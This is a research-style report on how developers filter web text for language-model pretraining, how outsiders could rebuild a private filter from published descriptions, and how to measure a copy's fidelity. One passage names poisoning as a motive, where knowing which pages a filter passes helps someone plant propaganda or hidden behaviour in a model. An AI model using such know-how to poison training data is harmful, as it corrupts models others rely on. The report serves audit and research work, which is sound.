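# Reconstructing a developer's private training-data filter, and what keeping it secret protects

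## How developers filter training text, and what outsiders can see

A large language model learns by predicting text, and most of that text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that anyone can download. Much of the archive is poor training material, such as menus, error messages, spam and duplicate pages. Developers therefore pass the raw crawl (the web text before filtering) through a series of data filters, which are rules or classifiers that select the documents to keep for training. Some research groups publish their filters along with the code, but the companies behind the best-known commercial models mostly keep theirs private. This raises the questions of how closely an outsider could rebuild such a filter and what the developer gains by hiding it.

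Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) give the fullest public view of a pipeline in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). They built a test bed that fixes the model and training procedure and varies only the data. Their starting pool holds all of Common Crawl from before 2023, about 200 billion documents or 240 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training set they made from it has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool.

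### One page through the pipeline

Li and colleagues give the example of a New York Times list of American flea markets from May 1990. The page arrives as HTML, so the developer must first extract the text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, which for this page includes the login prompt, the newspaper's whole section menu and a site index. The extraction program resiliparse removes nearly all of this but leaves a notice about the digitised archive. A stricter program, trafilatura, removes the notice too. Across a sample of 900,000 pages, Common Crawl's text averaged 6,580 characters per page, resiliparse's 3,227 and trafilatura's 2,901.

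The choice of extraction method affects the finished model. Li and colleagues test models on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Small models scored 20.7 with the ready-made text and about 24 with either extractor. The choice also affects anyone who wants to copy a filter, because every later stage uses the extracted text. Two people who run the same classifier on different extractions of the same page may get different results.

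Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that the page is in English, or in whatever languages the developer wants. The cut-off for keeping a page was 99% for C4, an early public web corpus, and 65% for the later RefinedWeb corpus. The page about flea markets should pass both cut-offs.

Developers then apply hand-written rules based on counts, such as words per document, symbols per word and repeated lines. One well-known rule removes any document in which a repeated line makes up more than 30% of the text. Another, from RefinedWeb, deletes lines that consist mainly of capitals or digits. Our page could lose a line or two under this rule because it contains telephone numbers and market names in capitals. Li and colleagues adopted all of the RefinedWeb rules.

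Deduplication works differently, because whether a page is kept also depends on the other pages collected. In one common method, MinHash, the program cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, reduces them to a compact signature and compares signatures. In another, a Bloom filter, it keeps a compressed record of the text it has already processed and drops any text that appears again. Li and colleagues found that models performed about equally well whichever method was used on their training data. If another site had copied the flea-market list, deduplication would probably remove one of the two copies, and which one might depend only on the order of processing.

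A learned quality classifier then scores each remaining document, and a threshold determines which ones stay. DCLM uses a percentile threshold that keeps the top 10% of documents. That figure is the classifier's keep rate, the share of documents a filter lets through, and is easy to mistake for the keep rate of the whole pipeline. If 10% of documents survive the classifier and 1.6% of tokens survive the whole pipeline, the earlier stages must have removed about five-sixths of the text, assuming the surviving documents are of roughly average length. With a percentile threshold, whether a page is kept also depends on how the rest of the pool scores. Some developers have added randomness too, such as OpenAI, whose 2020 filter for GPT-3 occasionally kept low-scoring pages at random.

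### Inside a learned quality classifier

A classifier that processes billions of pages must use little computation per page, and the standard choice is fastText, an open-source program from Facebook. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes its simple model. A look-up table holds a vector, a short list of numbers, for every word. The program averages the vectors of all the words in a document, and a linear classifier converts the average into a probability for each class. The output is f(BAx), where x records which words the document contains and in what proportion, A is the look-up table, B holds the classifier's weights, and f (the softmax function) turns raw scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and B together so that labelled examples receive a high probability for their correct label.

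Averaging word vectors loses word order, but fastText can recover some of it by also giving each pair of neighbouring words a vector, so that "not good" is no longer treated as just "not" plus "good". Because there are too many possible pairs to list, a hash function assigns them to ten million slots, and pairs in the same slot share a vector. Joulin and colleagues trained the program on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor. This simplicity makes the filter harder to keep secret, because a two-class filter of this kind can be reduced to one number per word or word pair.

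DCLM's filter is a fastText classifier with a short recipe (the examples, features, model type and threshold that went into it). Li and colleagues trained it on 400,000 documents, half labeled positive and half negative. Of the positives, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training chat assistants. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each forum example pairs a question with its best-rated answer, and was included only if the question's score was not negative, the answer's score was at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments. The negatives were random pages from an earlier version of the group's own RefinedWeb reproduction. These pages had already passed the hand-written rules, so a negative label marks a page as ordinary rather than bad.

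The classifier's features are single words and word pairs, and its score is the probability it assigns to the positive label. A list of fairground addresses has little in common with an explanation fit for a five-year-old, so the filter probably removes the flea market list at this step, though this is a guess.

Li and colleagues varied the recipe and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The scores below are again averages over the 22 tasks.

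| Positive examples | Share of documents kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages shared on Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 |

Dropping the word pairs lowered the score by one point, doubling the keep rate lowered it by 2.3, and changing the positive examples lowered it by between 3.5 and 6.3. This suggests that the positive examples are the most useful part of a recipe to know, and the part a developer would least want to reveal. The numbers are somewhat uncertain because Li and colleagues say they could not properly measure how much results vary between training runs.

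More elaborate filters did worse. In a comparison with smaller models, fastText scored 30.2, against 28.6 for a method that uses a language model to judge each page and 26.1 for one that ranks sites by their incoming links. The hand-written rules and deduplication alone scored 27.5. So a private quality filter may well be simple, though a company could develop its filter further than DCLM did.

### What the classifier picks out

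*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), found that such a filter mostly does not select the web pages that most resemble its positive examples. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish RedPajama-V2, a public web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, from various reference sets, including DCLM's pairing of OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive. They then kept smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of the corpus and trained models of 350 million parameters on each. Stricter filtering generally made the models better at ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but did not reliably make them better at predicting the reference text. For most reference sets, that ability improved at first and then declined, and with two of them the strictest filters left the model worse at it than no filter would have.

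The explanation is in the arithmetic of classification. Write p_ref(x) for the probability of finding document x in the reference set and p_web(x) for the probability of finding it in the web corpus. A classifier that separates the two sets as well as anything can gives x the score

p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

and this rises and falls with the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x). Suppose that encyclopedia-style pages make up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while worked answers to questions make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10. The filter ranks the worked answers far above the encyclopedia pages, although the reference set holds four times as many of the latter. (The figures are invented for illustration.) A high score takes some likeness to the reference set and also a good distance from the ordinary web.

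The filter therefore in effect sorts the reference set too. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten bands by classifier score and measured how well the models predicted each. As filtering tightened, prediction of the top band kept improving, while prediction of the bottom band got sharply worse. They then asked whether a developer with unlimited reference text should train on it directly. They built a large reference set by filtering the web corpus and keeping the top 20%, then used that set as the reference for a second filter, which kept the top 1%. A model trained on the second filter's output reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the large reference set.

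The classifier's score may not measure "quality". In a separate experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues damaged documents by shuffling their words. Models trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted the dirtier mixtures better than models trained on the dirty text itself, roughly as one would want from a scale of quality. Ranking documents by classifier score produced no such pattern. They conclude that filtering by classifier score is best seen as a way to match training data to the usual benchmarks.

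Their classifiers used sentence embeddings (vectors from a small neural network) rather than fastText's word counts, and the models were small, so the case for applying the result to DCLM's filter rests more on the ratio argument than on a direct test. The ratio depends on both the positive examples and the ordinary web pages they are compared with, so an outsider who knows the positive examples exactly but uses a different sample of ordinary pages will get a different ranking.

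Quality filters may not stay useful indefinitely. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) simulates a future in which computing power is plentiful and text is scarce by shrinking both Common Crawl and its filtered versions in proportion. Its results suggest that filters which help at small scale eventually do worse than using all the text. If so, a stolen quality filter would lose value over time.

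### Filters with other purposes

None of that applies to filters meant to keep something out. Li and colleagues separate methods that aim to improve performance from those that remove copyrighted text, toxic speech, private information, pages whose owners have opted out, or test questions. Toxicity filters and hazardous-content filters are often confused with quality filters, and with each other. A toxicity filter targets abuse, slurs and sexual material, while a hazardous-content filter targets knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, such as how to make a weapon. A careful laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen would probably pass both a quality filter and a toxicity filter. An argument about football that is full of swearing might fail both, even though it contains nothing hazardous.

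The filters also differ in the mistakes they make and how much those mistakes matter. If a quality filter drops a good page, the developer loses one page among billions, but a hazardous-content filter may have failed at its job if it lets through a single detailed document. Toxicity filters are notorious for removing harmless pages, and the RefinedWeb team avoided word block lists partly because they catch legal and medical pages. In practice, these categories overlap. When Li and colleagues asked a language model to rate pages for quality, they included a question about whether the page was free from harmful content. An outsider who sees that a page is missing from a training set cannot tell from that alone which filter removed it.

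### What developers publish

Li and colleagues released everything, including the pool, code, classifier and result. They did so partly because they found that the documentation of other models gave little detail, including for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

Company reports from 2025 and 2026 add little detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, a disclosure required by European law, names Common Crawl as a source and lists quality filtering, deduplication, safety filtering and further filtering to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) is slightly more specific. It describes a first filter that excludes personal-data aggregators and websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material, followed by deduplication. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026)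 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi had already quoted the word "several" from the card for an earlier Anthropic model.

Statements like these confirm that a filtering stage exists, but they omit the classifier's training examples, features, threshold and weights. Companies usually name the raw source, the stages and sometimes the kinds of website they exclude, and withhold whatever would let someone else run the filter. The obvious reasons are competition and fear of manipulation.

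### What an outsider has to work with, and why anyone would bother

In this report, the target filter is the developer's private filter, and a surrogate is a model that an outsider trains to make the same decisions. Outsiders can use four kinds of evidence to build a surrogate.

- The developer's description, which may be anything from a full recipe to the word "several".
- The kept documents, when a developer releases its training corpus. Since the raw crawl is public, an outsider can look up which pages are missing and so obtain examples of both verdicts, though some of the missing pages were merely duplicates.
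- The trained model. Its behaviour depends on the text it learned from, but also on everything else the developer did to it, so the filter's trace in it is faint and mixed with others.
- The filter's scores. Some open corpora carry a quality score beside each document. A company with a private filter has little reason to let strangers submit pages to it, so for the filters that matter most here this evidence is rare.

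An auditor may want a surrogate to check whether a filter discards a dialect, or writing from poorer places, more often than it should. The auditor can run the surrogate on test documents without the developer's permission. Researchers want copies so they can repeat and extend published work. Li and colleagues had to reproduce RefinedWeb's pipeline before they could improve on it.

Competitors have a financial reason to copy a filter, since copying an effective one would save them a long and expensive search. With the better of two training settings, adding the fastText filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 25.5% to 38.3% on the same computing budget. Guessing gives 25%, so the model trained without the filter did barely better than chance.

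The remaining motive is manipulation. Someone who wants to get particular text into a model, whether to advertise a product, spread propaganda or plant a hidden behaviour, would like to know in advance which pages a filter lets through. How good a surrogate must be depends on who is using it. The rival needs one that selects useful text, even if it disagrees with the target filter about many individual pages. The auditor and the manipulator need fidelity, meaning that the surrogate matches the target filter's actual decisions, including its mistakes.

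## What counts as a copy of a filter

Measuring how closely a surrogate matches a private filter requires a definition of a match. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) provides definitions that later researchers have adopted. The paper considers an attacker who copies an online classifier by sending it inputs, but its definitions work just as well for data filters.

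### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

For a document x, t(x) is the target filter's verdict, either keep or reject, and s(x) is the surrogate's verdict. Task accuracy is the probability that s(x) = y, where x is a random document from the pool and y is the correct verdict. This probability does not depend on t(x), so a surrogate can be more accurate than the filter it imitates.

Fidelity is the probability that the surrogate and the target give the same verdict, s(x) = t(x), on a random document from a stated set. The target's verdicts count as correct even when they are mistakes. Suppose a target filter wrongly rejects most pages written in Scots. A surrogate that keeps those pages is more accurate but has lower fidelity, and an auditor who relied on it would miss the fault. If the filter has a percentile threshold, the definition must also specify the pool of documents used to compute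 the percentile.

Functional equivalence means that s(x) = t(x) for every possible x, including gibberish and texts nobody has written. This is the closest match an outsider can aim for from a filter's behaviour alone. The outsider cannot recover the exact weights, because different weights can compute the same function. In fastText, whose output is f(BAx), doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves every output unchanged. An outsider cannot tell which version the developer holds and does not need to know.

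Task accuracy is hard to measure for quality filters because y is unknown: there is no agreed list of pages that belong in a training set. Developers instead train a model on the pages the filter keeps and test that model, as Li and colleagues did on 22 tasks. A hazardous-content filter is easier to grade because an expert can read a document and judge whether it would help someone make a weapon.

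### Why learning from answers falls short

The usual way to copy a classifier is to collect its answers on many inputs and train a new model on them. Jagielski and colleagues found that this works well for making an accurate copy. One of their targets, which read house numbers in photographs, was right 97.4% of the time. A copy trained on 4,000 of its answers and many unlabelled photographs was right 97.1% of the time and agreed with the target on 97.6% of test images.

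Perfect fidelity is harder to achieve because training involves chance. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on examples in random order, and graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies slightly from run to run. Suppose an attacker trains two copies on the same answers from the target, and chance alone makes them give different answers for some input. The target gives only one answer for that input, so at least one copy is wrong.

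Jagielski and colleagues measured how random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices in training, affect fidelity on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. Fidelity on ordinary test images was 93.4% with fresh seeds and 93.7% with the target's own seeds for both the starting weights and the order of examples. With fresh seeds, fidelity fell to 67.1% on images that the researchers had altered to fool the target and to 60.2% on random noise.

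Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, repeat the 93.4% figure as the maximum fidelity for an attacker who has the target's training data and settings. Jagielski and colleagues say much the same in their text, though the highest value in their own results is 93.7%. Gaps of this size are probably noise, since matching only one of the two seeds gave 93.1% or 93.2%, slightly worse than matching neither.

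Treating the number as a general ceiling would be a bigger mistake, because it comes from one dataset, on which ordinary accuracy was only 90%, and the house-number copy in the same study did better. It is also somewhat unclear what the number measures, since Jagielski and colleagues describe it both as agreement among ten copies and as fidelity to the target. Two copies could disagree with each other on 6.6% of images while each disagreed with the target on only 3.3%, if they never erred on the same image.

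Chance probably affects the training of a fastText filter less than that of a neural network, since the filter reduces to one number per word or word pair. It still has some effect, because fastText updates its weights from several processor threads at once and the timing varies. We cannot infer from the clothing experiment how much two such filters would differ.

An attacker can avoid the randomness of training by solving for the weights directly. Jagielski and colleagues did this for small networks with one hidden layer. Their copies agreed with the target on every test image for networks of up to 50,000 weights, and on 99.98% of them at 100,000 weights. The attacker must be able to choose inputs and read the raw outputs at high precision, which a developer with a private filter need not allow.

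### Measuring agreement

The percentage of documents on which a surrogate and its target agree is a misleading measure of fidelity when the target rejects most of what it receives. If the target keeps 100,000 documents from a pool of 1,000,000, and the surrogate also keeps 100,000, including 75,000 of the same ones, the two filters agree on 95% of the pool even though the surrogate misses a quarter of what the target keeps.

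| | Target keeps | Target rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate keeps | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Surrogate rejects | 25,000 | 875,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filters both select 75,000 documents and both reject 875,000, so they agree on 95% of the total. But the target rejects a quarter of the documents the surrogate selects, and the surrogate misses a quarter of those the target selects. A program that rejected every document would agree with the target on 90% of them.

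Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If the surrogate picked its 100,000 documents at random, both filters would keep a document 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would reject it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the most there could be:

(0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72.

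A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The invented figures below compare the same surrogate with some others.

| Surrogate | Overall agreement | Its picks that the target keeps | Target's picks that it finds | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 100,000, of which 75,000 shared | 95% | 75% | 75% | 0.72 |
| Keeps 200,000, of which 95,000 shared | 89% | 47.5% | 95% | 0.58 |
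| Keeps 100,000 at random | 82% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 90% | none to count | 0% | 0 |

The surrogate that keeps 200,000 documents finds nearly all of the documents the target keeps, but its overall agreement is lower than that of the one that rejects everything. A researcher who wants a shortlist of what probably entered a training set might well prefer it to the first surrogate. For a developer worried about manipulation, the relevant measure is the share of documents kept by a surrogate that the target also keeps, which is how often someone relying on the surrogate would be right about a page it passes. For a safety filter that removes one document in a thousand, a surrogate that removed nothing would agree with the filter on 99.9% of documents, so only the counts of removed documents are informative.

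An auditor needs the surrogate to agree with the target within the group under study. Suppose 10,000 of the million documents are in a minority dialect. The target keeps 200 of them, or 2%, while the surrogate keeps the same 200 and 800 more, or 10%, which is also the keep rate for the whole pool. An audit using the surrogate would miss a fivefold disparity, though the 800 errors lower overall agreement by only 0.08 of a percentage point.

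These invented numbers are close to those from a real case. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a French and English language model whose developers built their own quality filter. They had a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, grade 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, then trained a much smaller classifier to give the same grades. In their published results for 10,000 documents, the small classifier graded 2,630 as high, and the large model had given the same grade to 1,930 of those (73%). If "high" means keep and any other grade means reject, the two models agree on 87% of the documents, and kappa is about 0.67. The small classifier is a surrogate for the large model, but it learned from half a million of the large model's grades, far more than an outsider could expect to get.

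### Filters with the same aim can disagree

A rival might not care about any of these measures. FineWeb-Edu is a public web corpus whose classifier scores pages for educational value. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran that classifier and DCLM's on the same snapshot of Common Crawl. Together they rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but only 1.15 million were rated high by both, which is 22% of FineWeb-Edu's picks and 16% of DCLM's.

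In a larger sample from the same work, the classifiers rated about 8% and 11% of the text as high quality. If those shares hold for the documents in the snapshot, overall agreement would be about 85% but kappa only about 0.1. Neither filter is a copy of the other, yet the 8-billion-parameter models that the Nvidia researchers trained on each filter's picks had similar average scores over ten tests, 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu and 58.4 for DCLM.

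The averages don't show how the results differ between individual tests. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, also compared the two datasets. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and on school science questions, while DCLM did better on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, and on a test of common sense. In Nvidia's results, DCLM also led on HellaSwag and common sense, but it was slightly ahead on MMLU too, so some of these differences seem to depend on the training set-up.

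Godey and colleagues tested what four quality classifiers favour. They hid 35 questions from well-known benchmarks, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and had each classifier rank the whole collection. DCLM's classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the benchmark questions high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour them.

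Godey and colleagues attribute this to the examples each classifier learned from. DCLM's positive examples are instructions with answers and questions with explanations, which look much like exam questions. FineWeb-Edu's examples were graded using a prompt about usefulness for teaching. Gaperon's were graded using a prompt about accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, none of which particularly favors a question followed by its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the classifiers also differ in design, and 35 documents is a small sample.

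If benchmark questions have leaked onto the web and a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents by DCLM score, those questions become about twenty times as common in the training data as in the raw crawl. A surrogate that matched DCLM's filter on everything except the 35 hidden questions would have a fidelity of 99.965% but would misrepresent how the filter treats leaked exams.

Results also depend heavily on which documents are used to compare the filters. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored 462,494 documents with twelve public classifiers and compared their rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. DCLM's classifier correlated weakly with most of the others. Its correlation with an Nvidia quality classifier was −0.46, so in this sample, documents that one ranked high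 tended to be ranked low by the other.

But about half of the websites in that sample are not in English. The median DCLM score was 0.29 for those sites and 0.0005 for English ones, while the Nvidia classifier tended to score English sites higher. DCLM's own pipeline uses a language filter to remove non-English pages before the quality classifier runs, so the negative correlation may come largely from pages that the classifier would never score in use.

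A rival who cares only about a filter's usefulness may not be able to measure it just by testing the filter as a classifier. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2024) studied models that filter image-caption pairs by scoring how well each caption fits its image. It compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the accuracy of a new model trained on the pairs the filter selected. The two were not correlated. A model whose ImageNet performance was 30% lower than that of OpenAI's model could be just as good a filter, and some more accurate models made worse filters.

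The quality of a filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million good image-caption pairs and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered ones from the web. The models' accuracy on ImageNet declined gradually, but a small share of unfiltered pairs was enough to make the data they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data. Image filters may behave differently from text filters, and DCLM deliberately uses ordinary web pages as negatives. Still, a rival whose good examples are slightly contaminated could build a surrogate that performs well as a classifier but selects poor training data.

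### Training the same recipe twice

Even the developer cannot expect to reproduce its filter exactly by training it again. With the same positive examples, features and keep rate, two runs of the same recipe can still differ in the random seed, the order of the examples and possibly the negative examples, which Li and colleagues drew at random from a larger set of web pages.

Suppose each run keeps 100,000 documents out of a million, and 95,000 of those are the same in both. The runs then differ on 10,000 documents, or 1% of the pool, and kappa is 0.94. Unless some test shows that one run is better, the developer could use either.

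If an outsider obtains the recipe and trains a filter with it, the result is effectively a third run. On average, it differs from the developer's filter by the same 1% that separates the developer's own two runs. If d is the average disagreement between independent runs, an outsider with the full recipe can expect a fidelity of 1 − d without seeing the weights, so keeping the weights secret protects only the decisions on which runs disagree.

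Those disagreements are mostly about borderline documents. If a page scores far above the threshold, a small change in the weights will not remove it. Jagielski and colleagues similarly found that fidelity on clothing pictures was easiest to achieve for the most typical examples of each category. An auditor could therefore run the recipe several times and rely mainly on the verdicts that all the runs share.

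An experiment that changed much more than the seed gives some evidence on the likely size of d. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) ranked French web pages twice, once with a classifier trained on French and once with one trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Both classifiers used sentence embeddings from the same multilingual network. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.88. Kendall's tau, which they also report, implies that the two classifiers put a random pair of pages in the same order about 85% of the time. A language model trained on the Nordic classifier's picks scored slightly higher on average than one trained on the French classifier's.

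If two filters' scores were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.88, the filters would share only about two-thirds of their picks when each kept its top 10%. Two runs of a single recipe should agree considerably more, since they share a language and all their positive examples.

Changing the examples may reduce the match more. Turki and colleagues also trained a classifier on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan, and its correlation with the French one was only 0.71. They suggest that closely related languages interfere with one another. But this classifier also learned from a larger and different collection of positive examples, so the drop may have nothing to do with language. That would fit DCLM's results, in which the choice of positive examples mattered most.

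The two-runs argument requires the complete recipe, but published descriptions can leave out important steps. For example, Li and colleagues had to clean some of their positive examples because leftover content could have taught the classifier to rely on irrelevant features. A developer could also keep the positive examples private. That might protect the filter well, but the protection would come from keeping part of the recipe secret, rather than the weights. Whether keeping only the weights secret can protect a filter is a separate question.

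The value of d also depends on the documents. In the clothing experiment, chance in training affected about 7% of verdicts on ordinary images but 33% or more on altered images and noise. If text filters behave similarly, keeping the weights private hides little about how a filter classifies ordinary web pages and more about how it classifies unusual ones. To find out what private weights protect, the developer of a hazardous-content filter should therefore measure d on the rare documents the filter is meant to catch, where it could be much larger than on a random sample of the web.

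## Rebuilding a filter from its published description

OpenAI never released the quality filter it built for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but it published a description about half a page long. Several research groups have rebuilt the filter from that description, making different guesses where it was vague. As a result, some of what people believe about the GPT-3 filter comes from the copies.

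### How the GPT-3 filter worked

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe the filter in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It is a logistic regression, a linear classifier like the one inside fastText, that uses counts of the page's words, hashed into a fixed number of slots, as features. The positive examples came from WebText (pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes), Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl.

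Most filters compare the score with a fixed threshold, but OpenAI used a random one. For each page, the program drew a random number and kept the page if

np.random.pareto(α) > 1 − document_score, with α = 9.

The function in this line of code returns a number above x with probability (1 + x)^−α, so a page with score s stays in with probability (1 + (1 − s))^−9. The table shows this probability for a few scores. Its last column uses α = 3, the value in one of the rebuilds.

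| Score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 | Chance that two runs disagree, α = 9 | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 42% | 49% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 12.5% |

The third column limits how well any copy can do. If OpenAI had run the same filter with the same weights twice, the two runs would have disagreed about nearly half of the pages that scored 0.9. Someone who stole the weights would do no better at predicting which of those pages entered the training data, although the stolen filter would give every page exactly the right score. (The same chance decisions act as noise for anyone who tries to learn the filter from the pages it kept.)

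Low-scoring pages each had only about a 0.2% chance of being kept, but they may be very common in a raw crawl. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and finished with 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3%. If most of the raw pages scored close to zero, these pages could make up around 15% of what was left. OpenAI wanted some of them because it hoped to include documents unlike its positive examples.

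The line of code is also more useful than a description in words. In most textbooks, a Pareto distribution starts at 1. Since 1 − score is never above 1, a filter built on that definition would keep essentially every page. The numpy function that OpenAI used shifts the distribution to start at zero. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, gives the rule in mathematical notation that could easily be read in the textbook sense, though the paper's discard rates show that Gao used the shifted version. An outsider with only the words "Pareto-distributed threshold" might well get this wrong at first, but would notice when the filter removed nothing.

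### Two readings of the same half page

Most of the other gaps are harder to notice. OpenAI doesn't give the number of training examples, the proportions of the three positive sources, the number of hash slots, or any logistic regression settings. It also doesn't explain how it handled books, which are hundreds of times longer than a typical web page. When Li and colleagues tried a similar mix of positives for DCLM, they chose to cut the books into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens.

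It is unclear which documents OpenAI used as positive examples. OpenAI first says that it used WebText as its stand-in for high-quality documents, and a few lines later that the positives were curated datasets "such as" WebText, Wikipedia and the books. The positives could have been WebText alone, all three, or a larger set. The choice seems to matter, since in the DCLM experiments a GPT-3-style mix of positives did better than just OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText.

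The first rebuild, described in *The Pile* (2021), took the narrow reading. It produced Pile-CC, a filtered portion of Common Crawl included in a large open training corpus that volunteers at EleutherAI put together. Gururangan, Card and colleagues took the broad reading in the second rebuild, described in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They wanted to find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter preferred, so they tried to stay closer to the original.

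| | OpenAI's description | Pile-CC | Gururangan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | WebText, Wikipedia, web books | OpenWebText2 | OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3, 80 million words each |
| Negative examples | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Common Crawl | 240 million words from a Common Crawl snapshot of September 2019 |
| Model | Logistic regression | fastText | Logistic regression |
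| Features | Hashed words | Words and word pairs | Hashed words and word pairs |
| Keep rule | Random, α = 9 | Random, α = 3 | None, since they studied the scores |

Neither group had WebText. OpenWebText and OpenWebText2 also consist of pages that Reddit users had upvoted, but other people collected them at other times. For OpenWebText2, EleutherAI took the links from all Reddit submissions up to April 2020, dropped those with a combined score below 3, and ended up with about 17 million documents. These substitutes are probably decent, since WebText's recipe is simple and Reddit's links are public.

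The books are a worse problem, because OpenAI never said where its books came from. Gururangan and colleagues used Books3, which seems to come from a torrent of copyrighted e-books. In a preliminary look, they found that its most common authors were American and British writers, especially of romance, mysteries and children's books. If OpenAI's collection had different genres, its filter would have learned to score text differently.

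The Pile's builders were less concerned with matching OpenAI. They extracted their own text from Common Crawl's pages with a program called jusText, instead of using the ready-made text, and kept only English pages. They tried using the whole Pile as positive examples before settling on OpenWebText2. They chose α = 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed, whereas OpenAI chose α = 9 to match its classifier's scores on WebText. With α = 3, a page that scores zero has a one-in-eight chance of being kept, about 64 times its chance with α = 9.

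OpenAI's description does allow one rough test of a copy, which is to compare keep rates. *The Pile* reports keep rates for different values of α. At α = 9, its classifier would keep 6.0% of documents, while OpenAI kept 1.3% of bytes, so the figures aren't quite comparable. OpenAI's figure may also include deduplication, but that removed only about 10% of the data. Language could explain a good part of the gap, because the Pile's builders had already removed non-English pages, while OpenAI probably relied on the classifier to do this. Cleaner text extraction could explain some more. I doubt the published numbers are enough to tell how much of the gap comes from real differences between the classifiers.

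To fill the remaining gaps, Gururangan and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings and kept the one that best separated curated text from Common Crawl. Every combination included word pairs or longer runs of words, which OpenAI's description does not mention. The chosen combination classified 91.7% of held-out documents correctly. Labeling every document as Common Crawl would have been correct about 69% of the time.

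That figure is task accuracy, not a measure of how closely the copy matches OpenAI's filter. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how closely they match, because OpenAI has released neither the filter's scores nor the pages it kept. The search for the best settings may even have made the copy less like the original, since it would have passed over OpenAI's settings if they were mediocre.

Software defaults can also cause unintended differences. OpenAI's word-counting tool, from the data-processing system Spark, returns raw counts, so a long page has larger feature values than a short one. Gururangan and colleagues used scikit-learn, whose hashing tool by default rescales every document's features to the same overall size, and they don't report whether they changed this setting. The two filters might therefore treat long pages quite differently.

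### What researchers concluded from the copies

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this purpose because they cover similar subjects everywhere, and each school's address links its paper to census data.

The copy's scores depended strongly on subject and style. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

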